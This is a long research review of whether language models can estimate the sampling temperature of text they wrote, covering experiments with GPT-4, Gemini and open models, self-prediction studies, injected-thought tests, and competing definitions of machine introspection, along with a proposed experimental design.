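Longer texts should make the task easier, and an informal test suggests that they do. In comments on an online forum, a user called Lovre described an experiment with a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The model wrote 200 stories, each at a temperature drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5. Lovre then asked the model to guess each story's temperature, sampling every guess at temperature 1.

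Across 200 stories, the model's guesses had a correlation of about 0.62 with the true temperatures, which is far too large to be due to chance. When two stories were picked at random, the model gave the higher guess to the story sampled at the higher temperature 73% of the time, counting ties as half right, compared with 50% for random guessing. This rose to 83% when the true temperatures differed by more than 0.3.

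The correlation does not show that the guesses were close to the true temperatures. Guesses that all fell between 0.7 and 0.8 could produce the same correlation if they were in roughly the right order. Lovre gives no average error and did not compare the model with human readers.

Lovre used temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Below 0.5, the stories were all very similar to the one at temperature 0, so the guesses were similar too. Above 1.5, the model lost coherence so often and so quickly that the task became too easy. An example at 1.6 begins with a charming country and glistening rivers, but within a few lines it turns into fragments of program code and several languages. Some stories just below 1.5 may also have become incoherent, in which case part of the correlation comes from recognising obviously broken text.

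These results may differ from those of Song and colleagues for several reasons. A story has many more tokens than a sentence, so an unlikely one has more chances to appear. Every request was "Write me a story", so differences in style could come only from the sampler. The verdict came from a separate call at a fixed temperature, so a high temperature for the story did not add noise to the verdict. GPT-4 may also have been a better judge than the later models, though nothing in either test supports this. Changing one of these conditions at a time could show which matters most.

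Asking for a number also avoids an ambiguity in HIGH and LOW. When Lovre asked the same version of GPT-4 what temperature meant, it gave 0.8 as an example of a higher temperature and 0.2 as a lower one. An experimenter using a scale from 0 to 2 might count 0.8 as low, so a model could estimate the temperature perfectly and still give the wrong word. A drawback of asking for a number is that GPT-4 tended to give round numbers. Lovre concluded that it would be cleaner to show the model two stories and ask which had the higher temperature. If both stories answered the same request, this would also cancel out most of the effect of style.

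### Later work

A brief literature search through October 2026 found no study that repeated these tests with models released in 2026, fine-tuned a model to estimate its own temperature, or asked a model about its top-p or top-k. Of the tests it found, only Lovre's produced numeric estimates or used texts longer than a sentence. Song and colleagues' paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same abstract as the 2025 version.

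More recent papers mostly cite the two studies in passing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) accurately summarises what Song and colleagues found about the effect of style, but adds that a different model given the same prompt and text "can infer the temperature". Song and colleagues in fact found that models judging sentences this way were no more accurate than chance. The experiments in *In-Context Neurofeedback* test whether models can control their internal activations and don't involve temperature.

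*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined other tests of self-report and found a similar shortcut in some of them. Models had appeared to predict labels based on their own internal activations, but simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted them just as well. As with the crazy sentences, the models could have given the same answers from the text alone.

Some research gives a model control over its settings. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) adds small components to a language model that choose a temperature and a top-p value for each token, based on the model's internal state at that step. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) reviews other ways to choose a temperature from the context. Choosing a setting before the sampler picks a token is a different task from estimating it from tokens already picked. Unlike the models in the tests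 above, a model with such components would compute its own temperature at each step, but that value would still not appear in the text it reads.

Fine-tuning would be an obvious next experiment, but the training texts would need to cover many styles at every temperature. Otherwise, training could reinforce the model's existing association between creative writing and high temperature.

Top-p would probably be harder to judge than temperature, because a single sentence is too short to show that unlikely words are missing. The classifiers of Tay and colleagues did much better than chance on whole news articles, so a chat model might also succeed with texts of that length.

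## Whether the model that wrote a text judges it better than others

If another reader can judge a text's sampling temperature as well as the model that wrote it, there is no special reason to use that model. The writing model's potential advantage depends on the other reader, since a copy of the same model can match it almost exactly, but a different model may lack information that the writing model has.

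### What a copy can compute

At each token, a language model computes internal values, called activations, from the tokens up to that point. Serving software usually caches some of them for later steps. Only the tokens and the cache carry over from one step to the next, and anyone with the weights and the tokens can rebuild the cache. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, a copy that receives the same tokens in the same order therefore reaches the question about temperature in the same state as the original model and assigns the same probabilities to HIGH and LOW as the original does.

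The model asked about its own earlier text is often such a copy. By the time a user sends a follow-up question, the service may have deleted the cache, and another server may run the whole conversation through the weights again. In that case, the model answers questions about "your" earlier text by reading a transcript.

The copy must also receive the tokens in the same roles. A chat model's input contains markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, and the same sentence can have quite different probabilities when it is quoted in a user's message than when it appears in the assistant's reply.

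A model can judge the sampling settings of its own text better than an exact copy of itself only if its context contains something the copy's does not, mainly hidden reasoning. Suppose a model samples 900 tokens of reasoning and then a 100-token answer, all at one temperature, and each token is equally informative. The model has ten times as much evidence as a copy that sees only the answer, which cuts the standard error of its temperature estimate to about a third. A copy that also received the reasoning would do equally well. A hidden system prompt can also help, because a word that looks odd without the prompt may have been likely given it.

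### What a different model lacks

The model that wrote a text could have an advantage in inferring the decoding settings, even when other models see the same text, because they cannot reproduce its activations. Estimating temperature requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, and Mikhaylovskiy found that substituting another model's probabilities often gave systematic errors.

The earlier example about the elephant's clothes shows how this can go wrong. The word "collar" was strong evidence of a high temperature there, because the model that wrote the sentence gave it a probability of only 5%. Suppose a second model gives "collar" 60% and each of the two alternatives 20%. Under the second model, "collar" is 1.6 times as probable at a temperature of 0.5 as at 1.5, which makes it weak evidence of a low temperature.

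The model that wrote the text has the right probabilities, but it needs several further steps to use them. To register that a token was unlikely, it must compare the token with its prediction from one position earlier. Asvin G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that suggests models do something like this.

Surprisal alone does not indicate temperature, so the model would also have to compare each token's surprisal with the entropy at that step, combine the differences over the whole text, and express the result as HIGH, LOW or a number. A failure at any of these steps would hide the advantage, and ordinary training gives a model little obvious reason to learn them.

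### Judging their own sentences and each other's

In a second study with the same four models, Song and colleagues tested whether a model judges its own text better than other models do. They reused only the sentences that each model had written at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. Nine prompts, twelve temperatures and three runs give at most 324 sentences per model, half from each range.

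The study compares three conditions. In self-reflection, a model writes the sentence and judges its own temperature in the same response. In within-model prediction, the same model judges the temperature from the sentence in a separate call, and in across-model prediction, a different model does. The separate calls all ran at temperature 0. Their prompt quotes the sentence, states the style and subject of the original request, and asks for a short analysis that ends in HIGH or LOW.

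Accuracy was no better than chance in any condition. Self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and models judging in a separate call did no better on their own sentences than on those of other models. Song and colleagues conclude that the models relied on general knowledge of what high- and low-temperature text looks like and had no privileged access to their own temperature. They don't rule out that larger or better models might be more accurate.

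A study of 324 sentences could easily miss a true advantage of five percentage points. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 4 points if their errors are independent. The effective sample is also smaller than 324, because three runs of one prompt at temperature 0 should produce the same sentence each time.

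### Why the tie is weak evidence

All the models in this study judged mainly by the style that the prompt requested. More accurate token probabilities don't help a judge that ignores them, so a tie at chance does not show that the author of a text and another model have the same information. The study therefore cannot show whether a competent author would have an advantage.

The conditions also differed in how they sampled the verdict. Suppose a model always gives the correct verdict a probability of 70% at temperature 1. An outside judge with the same probabilities, run at temperature 0, would pick that verdict every time. Self-reflection samples the verdict at the temperature under test, so it would pick the correct one 64% of the time at 1.5 and 60% at 2. Averaged over the study's twelve temperatures, self-reflection would score about 78% and the outside judge 100%.

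Another difference favoured self-reflection. The outside judges saw one sentence, while the model that wrote it also had its own paragraph of reflection in context. When the temperature is high, that paragraph can reveal it more clearly than the sentence does. Higher accuracy from self-reflection would therefore not have proved privileged access either.

Within-model prediction was a poor test of what a copy of the author model can do, because its prompt put the quoted sentence before the original request. A language model's activations at one token cannot depend on later tokens, so the judge processes "tutu" before the request for a crazy sentence. Any internal signal of surprise at that word therefore reflects the wrong context. The judge can take the request into account afterwards, but the activations for the sentence don't change. A judge with the author's weights should have an advantage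 over a different model because it can compute the author's probabilities, and this prompt prevented that.

A single sentence may also have been too short for anyone to judge, as in the earlier example with ten nearly certain tokens. Song and colleagues did not estimate how well the best possible reader could do on their sentences, so it is unknown how far below that limit the models fell.

Song and colleagues can reasonably reply that none of these objections is evidence of an advantage. Anyone who claims that a model has privileged access to its temperature must show that it judges that temperature better than another reader does. The Gemini responses that Comșa and Shanahan published cannot show this, because no other model judged the same sentences. The null result holds for the four models tested with these prompts, but it is much weaker evidence of how models would do once they have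 learned to look for the right signs.

### Models that predict their own answers

Models do show an advantage over other models on a different task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict a simple property of an answer they would give. For example, one prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country. A model that would answer "Togo" should reply "o" when asked for the second character of its hypothetical answer. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared its prediction with its actual answer at temperature 0.

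Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common response to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To check whether the examples alone explained the gain, they fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both models on six held-out datasets.

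| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other model predicted them, by about 15 points on average. GPT-4o being the better predictor would not explain this. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

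Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without including any questions about hypothetical answers. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the models had not simply memorised facts about themselves.

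Another of their measurements is more relevant to judging temperature. They sampled answers and predictions 20 times per prompt at temperature 1 and compared the two sets of frequencies. On lists of animals, the average deviation for Llama was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, but 21.3 after training on another model's. The training examples were sampled at temperature 0, so they contained no information about how often the less likely answers occur. The trained model's predictions must have depended in some way on its own output probabilities.

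Those probabilities concerned one short answer, whereas a model judging temperature has to compare hundreds of sampled tokens with their alternatives. The models in the study also failed to predict properties that depend on a long output, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Judging temperature is easier in one respect, because the text is already in the context and the model does not have to predict it.

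The result may not require self-knowledge. A model may answer the question about the second character in two ordinary steps, by naming the next country and then picking out its second letter. If it names the country it would usually name, it will predict its own output well. Binder and colleagues propose much the same mechanism, which they call self-simulation, but they count it as introspection.

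In either case, a copy of the model would do just as well. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) object in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* that the experiment compares a model with a different type of model, and that shared training could produce the advantage without any first-person access. The objection limits what the experiment shows about introspection, but the advantage over different models remains.

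Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that, on average over four tasks, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, even without fine-tuning (p = 0.021). One task closely resembles judging temperature. A model sees an answer and five possible questions, the original and four paraphrases, and must pick the one that produced the answer. Ideally, it would choose the question under which the answer is most probable, just as a maximum-likelihood estimate chooses the temperature under which a text is most probable.

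The ten models scored between 36% and 61% on this task, where guessing would give 20%, so they can sometimes infer a hidden cause from a text. But the advantage for self-prediction may not extend to this task, which is the closest to inferring temperature. The results table has a row labelled "Self Introspection" with a score of 39%, below the ten models' average of 43%. The caption does not define the row, but if it is the average score of models judging their own answers, they had no advantage.

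An advantage may also be hard to see when models mostly agree. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether a model's internal representations predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's representations do. Among questions on which the models disagreed, a model's own representations were better predictors for factual questions but not for mathematics. This suggests testing temperature inference on texts to which the model that wrote them and the other model assign different probabilities. Qwen3-8B's logits already worked well on text from Qwen3-4B, so comparing those two would leave little room for the model that wrote the text to do better.

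### Inference and direct access

A model can only infer its temperature from the tokens in its context, but some other facts about a model directly affect its activations. Lederman and Mahowald studied one such fact and tried to separate inference from direct access. They compare the two to ways a person can tell they are drunk, either by inferring it from seeing the world spin or by simply feeling drunk.

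Lederman and Mahowald's experiment adds a pattern of activations associated with a word, such as "blood", to a model, which then has to say whether it detects an "injected thought". The model could detect the pattern directly, or it could infer the injection from how improbable the prompt seems. The pattern makes the model assign a higher probability to text about blood, so it assigns an ordinary prompt a low one. Lederman and Mahowald call this inference probability matching, and it resembles what a model would have to do to judge its temperature.

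To test whether probability matching explained the detections, researchers asked Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama 3.1 405B about 821 injected words in two ways. In the first-person condition, the model reported on itself. In the third-person condition, it received the same injection but read a transcript involving another model and judged whether that model had an injected thought. Probability matching should produce equal detection rates, because the prompt is equally improbable in both conditions. At the settings with the largest gaps, the first-person rate was higher than the third-person rate by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 15 for Llama. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

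Lederman and Mahowald first took this gap as evidence of direct access, but in an appendix to a later version they explain why they lost confidence in that interpretation. The third-person prompt was much longer than the first-person one, and this difference caused much of the gap. When they gave Qwen an equally long prompt that presented the transcript as its own conversation, it detected injections in the early layers about as rarely as in the third-person condition. Shortening the third-person prompt raised the detection rate considerably, though it often stayed below the first-person rate.

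The comparison by Song and colleagues has a similar weakness, because their self-reflection and prediction prompts differ in length, order and format. If self-reflection had done better, one of those differences could have explained it.

Another experiment by Lederman and Mahowald shows that models can judge themselves and others by different standards. They replaced the word "Ok" in the set-up conversation with an out-of-place word such as "Blood". With no injection, Qwen said in 58% of trials that the other model had an injected thought, and Llama did so in 29%. Neither ever said this about itself, although the odd word was just as visible in that case. A model could likewise be more willing to call another model's temperature high than its own. Its accuracy would then differ between judging itself and judging another model, even if it had the same information in both cases.

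### A decisive test

None of the experiments so far has had the model that wrote the texts and other readers judge the same informative texts under the same conditions. Lovre's test with GPT-4 came closest, but no other model judged the stories. A better test could use two open models of similar ability, from families that assign different probabilities to the same text.

Both models would answer the same few hundred requests at several temperatures, with truncation switched off. Every request would appear equally often at each temperature, so the requested style would not reveal the temperature. The temperatures should be high enough that the texts differ but low enough that they stay coherent.

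The length of the texts determines how well any judge can do. Take the earlier two-token examples, and suppose a reader has to decide between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.2, which are equally common. The best method is to compute the probability of the text at each temperature and choose the larger. Its accuracy depends on the number of tokens and on the gap between the two logits:

| Tokens | Logit gap of 2 at every step | Logit gap of 8 at every step |
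|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 51% |
| 200 | 97% | 61% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

Real texts mix uncertain and nearly certain steps, so the experimenter would have to calculate this ceiling from the actual logits in a pilot run. A text length that puts the ceiling at about 90% would be a good choice, because at 55% the model that wrote the text could have almost no advantage, and at 100% every reader might reach the ceiling.

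After generating a text, the experimenter would leave it in the assistant's turn and ask the question in a new message, sampling every judge's answer at the same fixed temperature. With open weights, the experimenter could read the probabilities of HIGH and LOW directly instead of sampling a verdict. Ranking the texts by the probability of HIGH and computing the AUROC would keep the score from being affected by a general preference for either word, or by a model's bias against calling its own temperature high, as long as that bias is the same for every text.

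The same texts would then go to six judges:

| Judge | What it receives | What its score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Its own conversation, plus the question | How well the model judges itself |
| A copy with the same weights | The same tokens in the same roles | Whether rounding or hidden text affects the result |
| The same weights as an outside reader | The request, then the text, both in a user's message | How much the framing matters |
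| A different model | The same user's message | How well a reader does without the author's probabilities |
| A trained classifier | The request and the text | How much information the words contain |
| The likelihood estimate | The author's logits for every token | The ceiling |

The copy should match the author, and a clear difference would suggest a flaw in the experiment or text that only one of them received. The fairest comparison with a different model uses the author's weights as an outside reader, because both judges then receive the same prompt. The request comes before the text, so the judge with the author's weights has at least a chance to compute suitable probabilities. Telling both judges that another model wrote the text would keep the wording the same.

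Both models should judge both sets of texts, as in the experiment by Binder and colleagues. Suppose model A scores 70% on its own texts and 62% on model B's, while model B scores 66% on its own and 64% on model A's. The models average 68% on their own texts and 63% on each other's, an advantage of 5 points. Averaging cancels out any difference in the models' skill as judges or in the difficulty of their texts. Detecting a 5-point difference reliably at these accuracies would take about 1,300 texts per condition if the judges' errors were independent, and fewer if they tended to misjudge the same texts.

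Models that judge by creativity would probably fail this test too, so a second round should add training. The experimenter would fine-tune both models on the same labelled texts from one of them and test them on new requests, then repeat this with texts from the other. If each model learned to judge its own texts better than the other model did, it would have found a way to use its own probabilities. If neither model had an advantage on its own texts and both stayed far below the likelihood estimate, the texts would contain enough information, but the model that wrote them would be unable to use the probabilities it had computed to judge them.

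## Whether a temperature estimate of this kind counts as introspection

Even if a model learned to estimate its own temperature accurately, researchers would disagree about whether it was introspecting. Comșa and Shanahan would say it was, because the temperature helped to cause the answer. Song and colleagues would agree only if the model did better than an outsider could. The label matters because many people treat introspective reports as evidence of conscious experience, although Comșa and Shanahan presume the model has none in this case.

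### A causal definition

Comșa and Shanahan call a language model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

They contrast the temperature reports with a case that fails this test. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The reply listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. The model was probably imitating human writers' accounts of their work, which are common in training data. Imitation is a less likely explanation for a temperature report, since people have no sampling temperature to describe. In a temperature report, the setting affects the sentence the model writes, and the model reaches its estimate by reasoning about that sentence.

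The definition leaves out two features that philosophers have traditionally attributed to introspection. One is immediacy, the idea that a mind knows its own states directly. The other is privileged access, which Aoki and colleagues illustrate with hunger: you know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from what you say or how you look.

Comșa and Shanahan leave these features out because both are disputed even for humans. On some accounts, people learn about their own minds the same way they learn about other people's. Someone who notices that she has snapped at three colleagues and concludes that she is angry has interpreted her own behavior much as a colleague would. If that is introspection, a model that infers its temperature from its own sentence is doing something similar. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on whether these accounts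 are correct, so their argument is conditional on them.

They also consider the worry that a conversation has no single continuing author. Any model can receive the transcript of another model's conversation and carry on as if it had written the earlier replies, so a report about "my" earlier sentence may come from a different instance. To address this, they ask for the sentence, the reflection and the verdict in one response, which they treat as a single operation by one entity, the conversational agent. They claim only that this partly mitigates the problem. Using one response doesn't change how information passes from one token to the next, but it ensures that the same temperature setting applies to the sentence and the verdict, whereas separate requests could have different settings.

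Cappelen and Dever (2024), by contrast, argue in *Introspective Machines* that language models may genuinely be able to introspect and could even be better at it than people.

### A comparative definition

Song and colleagues object to the causal definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the reading and the reading caused the report, so the definition seems to count this as introspection, which is intuitively wrong. Comșa and Shanahan could reply that the report must rest on internal activity at the time of reporting, whereas this reading is from earlier. But the same problem arises if the thermometer is still in the person's mouth.

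Song and colleagues propose that an AI system introspects when it gets information about its own internal states through a process that is more reliable than any process available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. The system's reports need not be perfectly reliable.

Their reason is mainly practical. If models could introspect, people could learn about a model's honesty or confidence by asking it, without relying on an outside evaluator. A self-report that is no better than the evaluator's judgement adds nothing. A model that infers the temperature from text it has written fails the test, because a third party can prompt the model and make the same inference.

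*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds this definition more compelling than the causal one. In its experiments with injected thoughts, a reply counted as introspective awareness only if the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept. Once it had mentioned the concept, the model could have inferred the injection from its own words, just as it could infer a temperature.

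### Zakharova's objections

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, rejects the causal definition on three grounds, each of which she considers sufficient.

Zakharova's first objection is that language models have no persisting subject. Introspection takes time, so the same subject must have the state and then judge it. A model may play a character who reflects on itself, but a fictional diary can portray such a character too, and the diary is not evidence that the character exists. Zakharova draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who notes that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre. On Derek Parfit's theory of personal identity, a subject persists through causal connections between psychological states, such as memories and lasting beliefs. Zakharova argues that a stored transcript is not enough for a subject to persist.

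If she is right, no self-report by a current model is introspective, however accurate, so results about temperature could not support or weaken the objection.

The second objection is for readers who think a subject might exist for the length of a conversation, or even a single step of processing. It concerns immunity to error through misidentification. Sydney Shoemaker's example is again hunger. A person who feels hungry in the usual way may be wrong about the feeling, but cannot sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. A model that judges temperature from a text has no such immunity, because it still makes sense to ask, in Zakharova's words, "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?"

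She compares the model to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges, from the text alone, whether they were anxious or confident when they wrote it. They may well be right, but they could have judged a stranger's paragraph in the same way. An experimenter can easily write the start of a model's reply, and the model may then judge the experimenter's words as its own.

Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own texts better than other models' texts. Song and colleagues had published such a comparison two months earlier and found no difference. Zakharova's objection doesn't depend on the result, because it is about the kind of evidence a model uses. A model that was unusually good at judging its own texts might still be unable to tell that it had written them.

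The third objection is that the definition covers ordinary self-regulation. Zakharova describes a house whose networked thermostats monitor each room, adjust the heating and send readings to the owner's phone. The system monitors its own states, uses them to control its behavior and reports them, yet nobody would say it introspects.

This objection mainly targets a definition by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, which Zakharova groups with Comșa and Shanahan's. Kammerer and Frankish say a system introspects when it represents its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. They could reply that thermostats have no mental states. Zakharova answers that a system with mental states could have an identical monitoring mechanism, so the mechanism cannot be what makes a process introspective.

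The two definitions differ more than this grouping suggests. Kammerer and Frankish define introspection in terms of mental states, and a temperature setting is hardly one. Comșa and Shanahan deliberately refer to "internal states" instead. Kammerer and Frankish also say that scientists who infer their own mental states by applying a theory to behavioural data are not introspecting. Gemini did something very similar when it applied a rule about creative text to its own sentence. The temperature reports may therefore meet Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition but not Kammerer and Frankish's.

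Comșa and Shanahan define introspection only for language models, so the thermostats are not strictly a counterexample. But Comșa and Shanahan do not explain why a causal link between a state and a report should be enough to count as introspection in a language model when it isn't enough in a heating system.

### A sceptical essay and the replies

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on an online forum, raises a different problem for the causal definition. It argues that the definition needs to specify the causal process, because it is easy to think of processes that link a state to a report in the wrong way.

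In the temperature test, the same sampler produces both the text and the verdict, so a high temperature can make a HIGH answer more likely whatever the model has written. That answer would be accurate even though the model had not detected anything. Comșa and Shanahan require a "relevant" causal connection, which presumably rules this out, but they don't say what makes a connection relevant.

The essay also questions whether temperature is internal to the model. Temperature affects how the sampler uses the model's probabilities, not how the model computes them. The setting is internal if "the model" means the whole text-generating system, but if it means the network alone, temperature is a fact about the network's surroundings and neither definition applies. Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" broadly for processes hidden from the user, but in their experiments the caller chose the temperature.

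The author considers temperature a poor test of introspection in any case. People can tell very high temperatures from very low ones without seeing any activations, so a model's ability to do the same is little evidence of introspection. Real introspection would require the model to compare the tokens in the text with its own earlier predictions, and the network's structure makes this difficult. Those predictions become accurate only in the later layers. When the model judges the text, each layer can draw only on earlier layers' processing of previous tokens, so the early layers have access only to rough predictions. By the time better ones are available, few layers remain to make the comparison and produce an answer.

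This difficulty is less serious if the model reasons in writing. Once it has written that a word was unexpected, that remark enters the network at the first layer, and every layer can use it. The internal signal that Asvin G. and Lindsey found also suggests that models make a rough version of the comparison during ordinary writing.

A model might have such a signal and still not use it in its answers. According to the essay, a model has little reason to connect the word "I" with its own processing, because other people wrote most of the text in its training data.

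The replies to the essay are about other kinds of introspection. One commenter had added an activation pattern to one of five sentences and asked the model to identify the sentence. This test was meant to avoid the essay's objections by requiring the model to locate a change inside itself. The essay's author agreed that the design was an improvement but found the results "suspiciously good" for such small models. Another commenter argued that predicting what people say when they introspect trains a model in acting rather than introspection.

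### Five ways to get the temperature right

The two definitions can be compared on five ways a model might reach a correct answer. For this comparison, temperature counts as an internal state.

| Source of the answer | Causal definition | Comparative definition |
|---|---|---|
| A visible sample sentence | Introspection | Not introspection |
| A hidden draft | Introspection | Not introspection if outsiders can obtain a similar draft |
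| A tool that returns the model's token probabilities | Introspection | Not introspection if outsiders can use the tool |
| A system prompt that states the temperature | Depends on how the value got there | Not introspection if outsiders can see the prompt |
| An internal signal of improbable tokens | Introspection | Depends on what counts as cost |

When a model judges its temperature from a visible sentence it wrote, the causal definition counts this as introspection only if the temperature's effect on the sentence influences the verdict. If the model answers HIGH because the user asked for a crazy sentence, it would have answered HIGH at any temperature, so a correct answer is a coincidence. Under the comparative definition, even a good inference does not count, because anyone can read the sentence and make the same inference.

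Comșa and Shanahan say that a model could carry out the same reasoning in a monologue that the user never sees. The causal chain would be unchanged, so they would still count the report as introspective. A user who sees only the estimate has much less evidence than the model. Song and colleagues reply that a third party could prompt the model for some text and judge that instead. This works only if the new text is sampled at the same temperature. A service can use a different setting for each request, and an outsider who doesn't know the setting cannot tell whether it has changed. In that situation, the hidden monologue could give the model an advantage over the outsider.

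Some people would exclude drafts altogether. The forum post *Introspection in LLMs* limits introspection to a single pass through the network, because once a model has written something, it is hard to tell direct knowledge from inference. A commenter objected that this difficulty in measurement doesn't justify narrowing the concept, and that some of a model's thinking extends over many tokens.

Suppose a model sends its text to a program that returns the probability it gave to every possible token at each step, and then calculates the maximum-likelihood estimate of the temperature. This is probably the most accurate method for a long text. Comșa and Shanahan allow a model to use tools, such as short Python programs, when it reasons about its internal states. But the model is in much the same position as a scientist studying a scan of their own brain, which Kammerer and Frankish don't count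 as introspection. The comparative definition gives an odd result if the provider offers the tool only to the model, because the model would then have an advantage over outsiders only because of the provider's access rules.

A system prompt that states the temperature is the closest case to the thermometer. If software reads the current setting and copies it into the prompt, the setting causes the report. If an operator types 0.7 into both the prompt and the sampler's configuration, the operator's decision causes both the setting and the report, and the setting does not cause the report. The model would still report 0.7 if someone changed the sampler but not the prompt.

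The comparative definition has trouble with this case too. An outsider who can't see the prompt cannot match the model's accuracy with a similar amount of computation, and seeing the prompt might well count as "special knowledge of the situation". Copying a number from the prompt would then count as introspection if the definition is read literally. The sleeping patient would also pass if nobody else could see the thermometer. Song and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they compare the model with a third party who uses "the very same method". But if an outsider may have everything the model has, including its weights, no model can be more reliable than the outsider, and only the amount of computation could distinguish them.

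### When the counting of cost begins

The internal signal is the hardest case for the comparative definition. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens, its activations encode how unlikely each one was, and it uses this signal to judge the temperature. A copy with the same weights can recreate the signal by reading the text, which takes about as much computation as the original model used to process the same tokens.

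If the question and answer take 20 tokens, the copy processes 220 tokens. The author also processes 220 if the count includes writing the text. The two are then equally reliable for the same amount of processing, so the author is not introspecting. But the author may have written the text for some other reason, such as a user's request for a story. If the count starts with the question, the author processes only 20 tokens. An outsider that could read only 20 tokens would do much worse, so on this count an author that made good use of its signal would be introspecting.

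Song and colleagues count only computation, not other resources, so slower hardware makes no difference, but they don't say when the counting begins. Their argument about visible text suggests that they include the computation used to write the text. When they compare a model that prompts itself with a third party that prompts it, the computation on both sides includes generating the text.

Both ways of counting computation have awkward consequences. If we count only what happens after the question is asked, a model judging its own visible sentence has an advantage over an outsider, because it has already processed the sentence. Its judgment would then count as introspection, though this is the case Song and colleagues set out to exclude. The result would also depend on whether the server has kept the cached activations, because without them the model has to process its text again and loses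 its advantage.

If the computation used to write the text is counted, an ordinary model can never introspect on its temperature, whatever an experiment finds, because it has to infer the setting from text that a copy can process with the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues say that a model would be introspecting if it read its temperature from an internal configuration that outsiders could reach only with a computationally intensive probe. But an ordinary model's network contains no such configuration, because temperature is a setting of the sampler.

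The definition is easier to apply if the third party is a different model. The author could then be more reliable than the third party, however the computation is counted. But the author would have to report what it has computed, and the evidence that models can do this is weak. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

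### What experiments can settle

Part of the dispute is about definitions. No measurement can show whether introspection requires an advantage over outsiders, whether the sampler is part of the model, or when to start counting computation. Researchers can answer these questions differently and still agree about what every model does. The answers matter, though, when someone draws further conclusions from calling an estimate introspection. For example, a model that meets the causal definition by reading its own sentence gives no more evidence of consciousness than it would by reading someone else's.

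Experiments can show whether temperature affects a model's verdict through the text. Song and colleagues first say that the models may have enough causal sensitivity to satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but later say that their results undermine claims of a causal process. Their data cannot show which statement is right, but the test proposed earlier could, by using the same requests at every temperature and sampling all verdicts at one fixed temperature.

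A fair test for an advantage over outsiders requires training the outsider too, since an untrained one might do worse simply because it had not learned the task. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report signals from their own activations, proposes training a different model to predict the first model's response.

With open weights, researchers could also test whether a model uses its internal signal by weakening or strengthening the signal without changing the text, then checking whether the verdict changes. A change would show that the verdict depends on the signal, but the signal might still represent oddness in general rather than temperature. Singh and colleagues found this kind of confusion in a related experiment. Some open models could detect that researchers had altered their activations, but they often also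 reported an alteration when a prompt merely told them to be obsessed with a concept. A temperature experiment would need similar controls, such as text that is odd because of the prompt or because the experimenter wrote it.

Singh and colleagues also argue that accurate reports cannot establish introspection in the strong sense, even when they depend on internal states. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. It would often be right without representing those activations as the model's own. Researchers would need evidence about how the network is organised to rule out such a mechanism. Singh and colleagues direct this argument at claims that models can inspect their hidden states, and accept that inferential introspection is easier to achieve.

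Song and colleagues' practical claim can be tested without defining introspection. An experimenter could ask outside readers to judge the temperature of a set of texts, then show the readers the estimates of the model that wrote them and let the readers revise their answers. If their accuracy did not improve, the self-reports would have added nothing for those readers.
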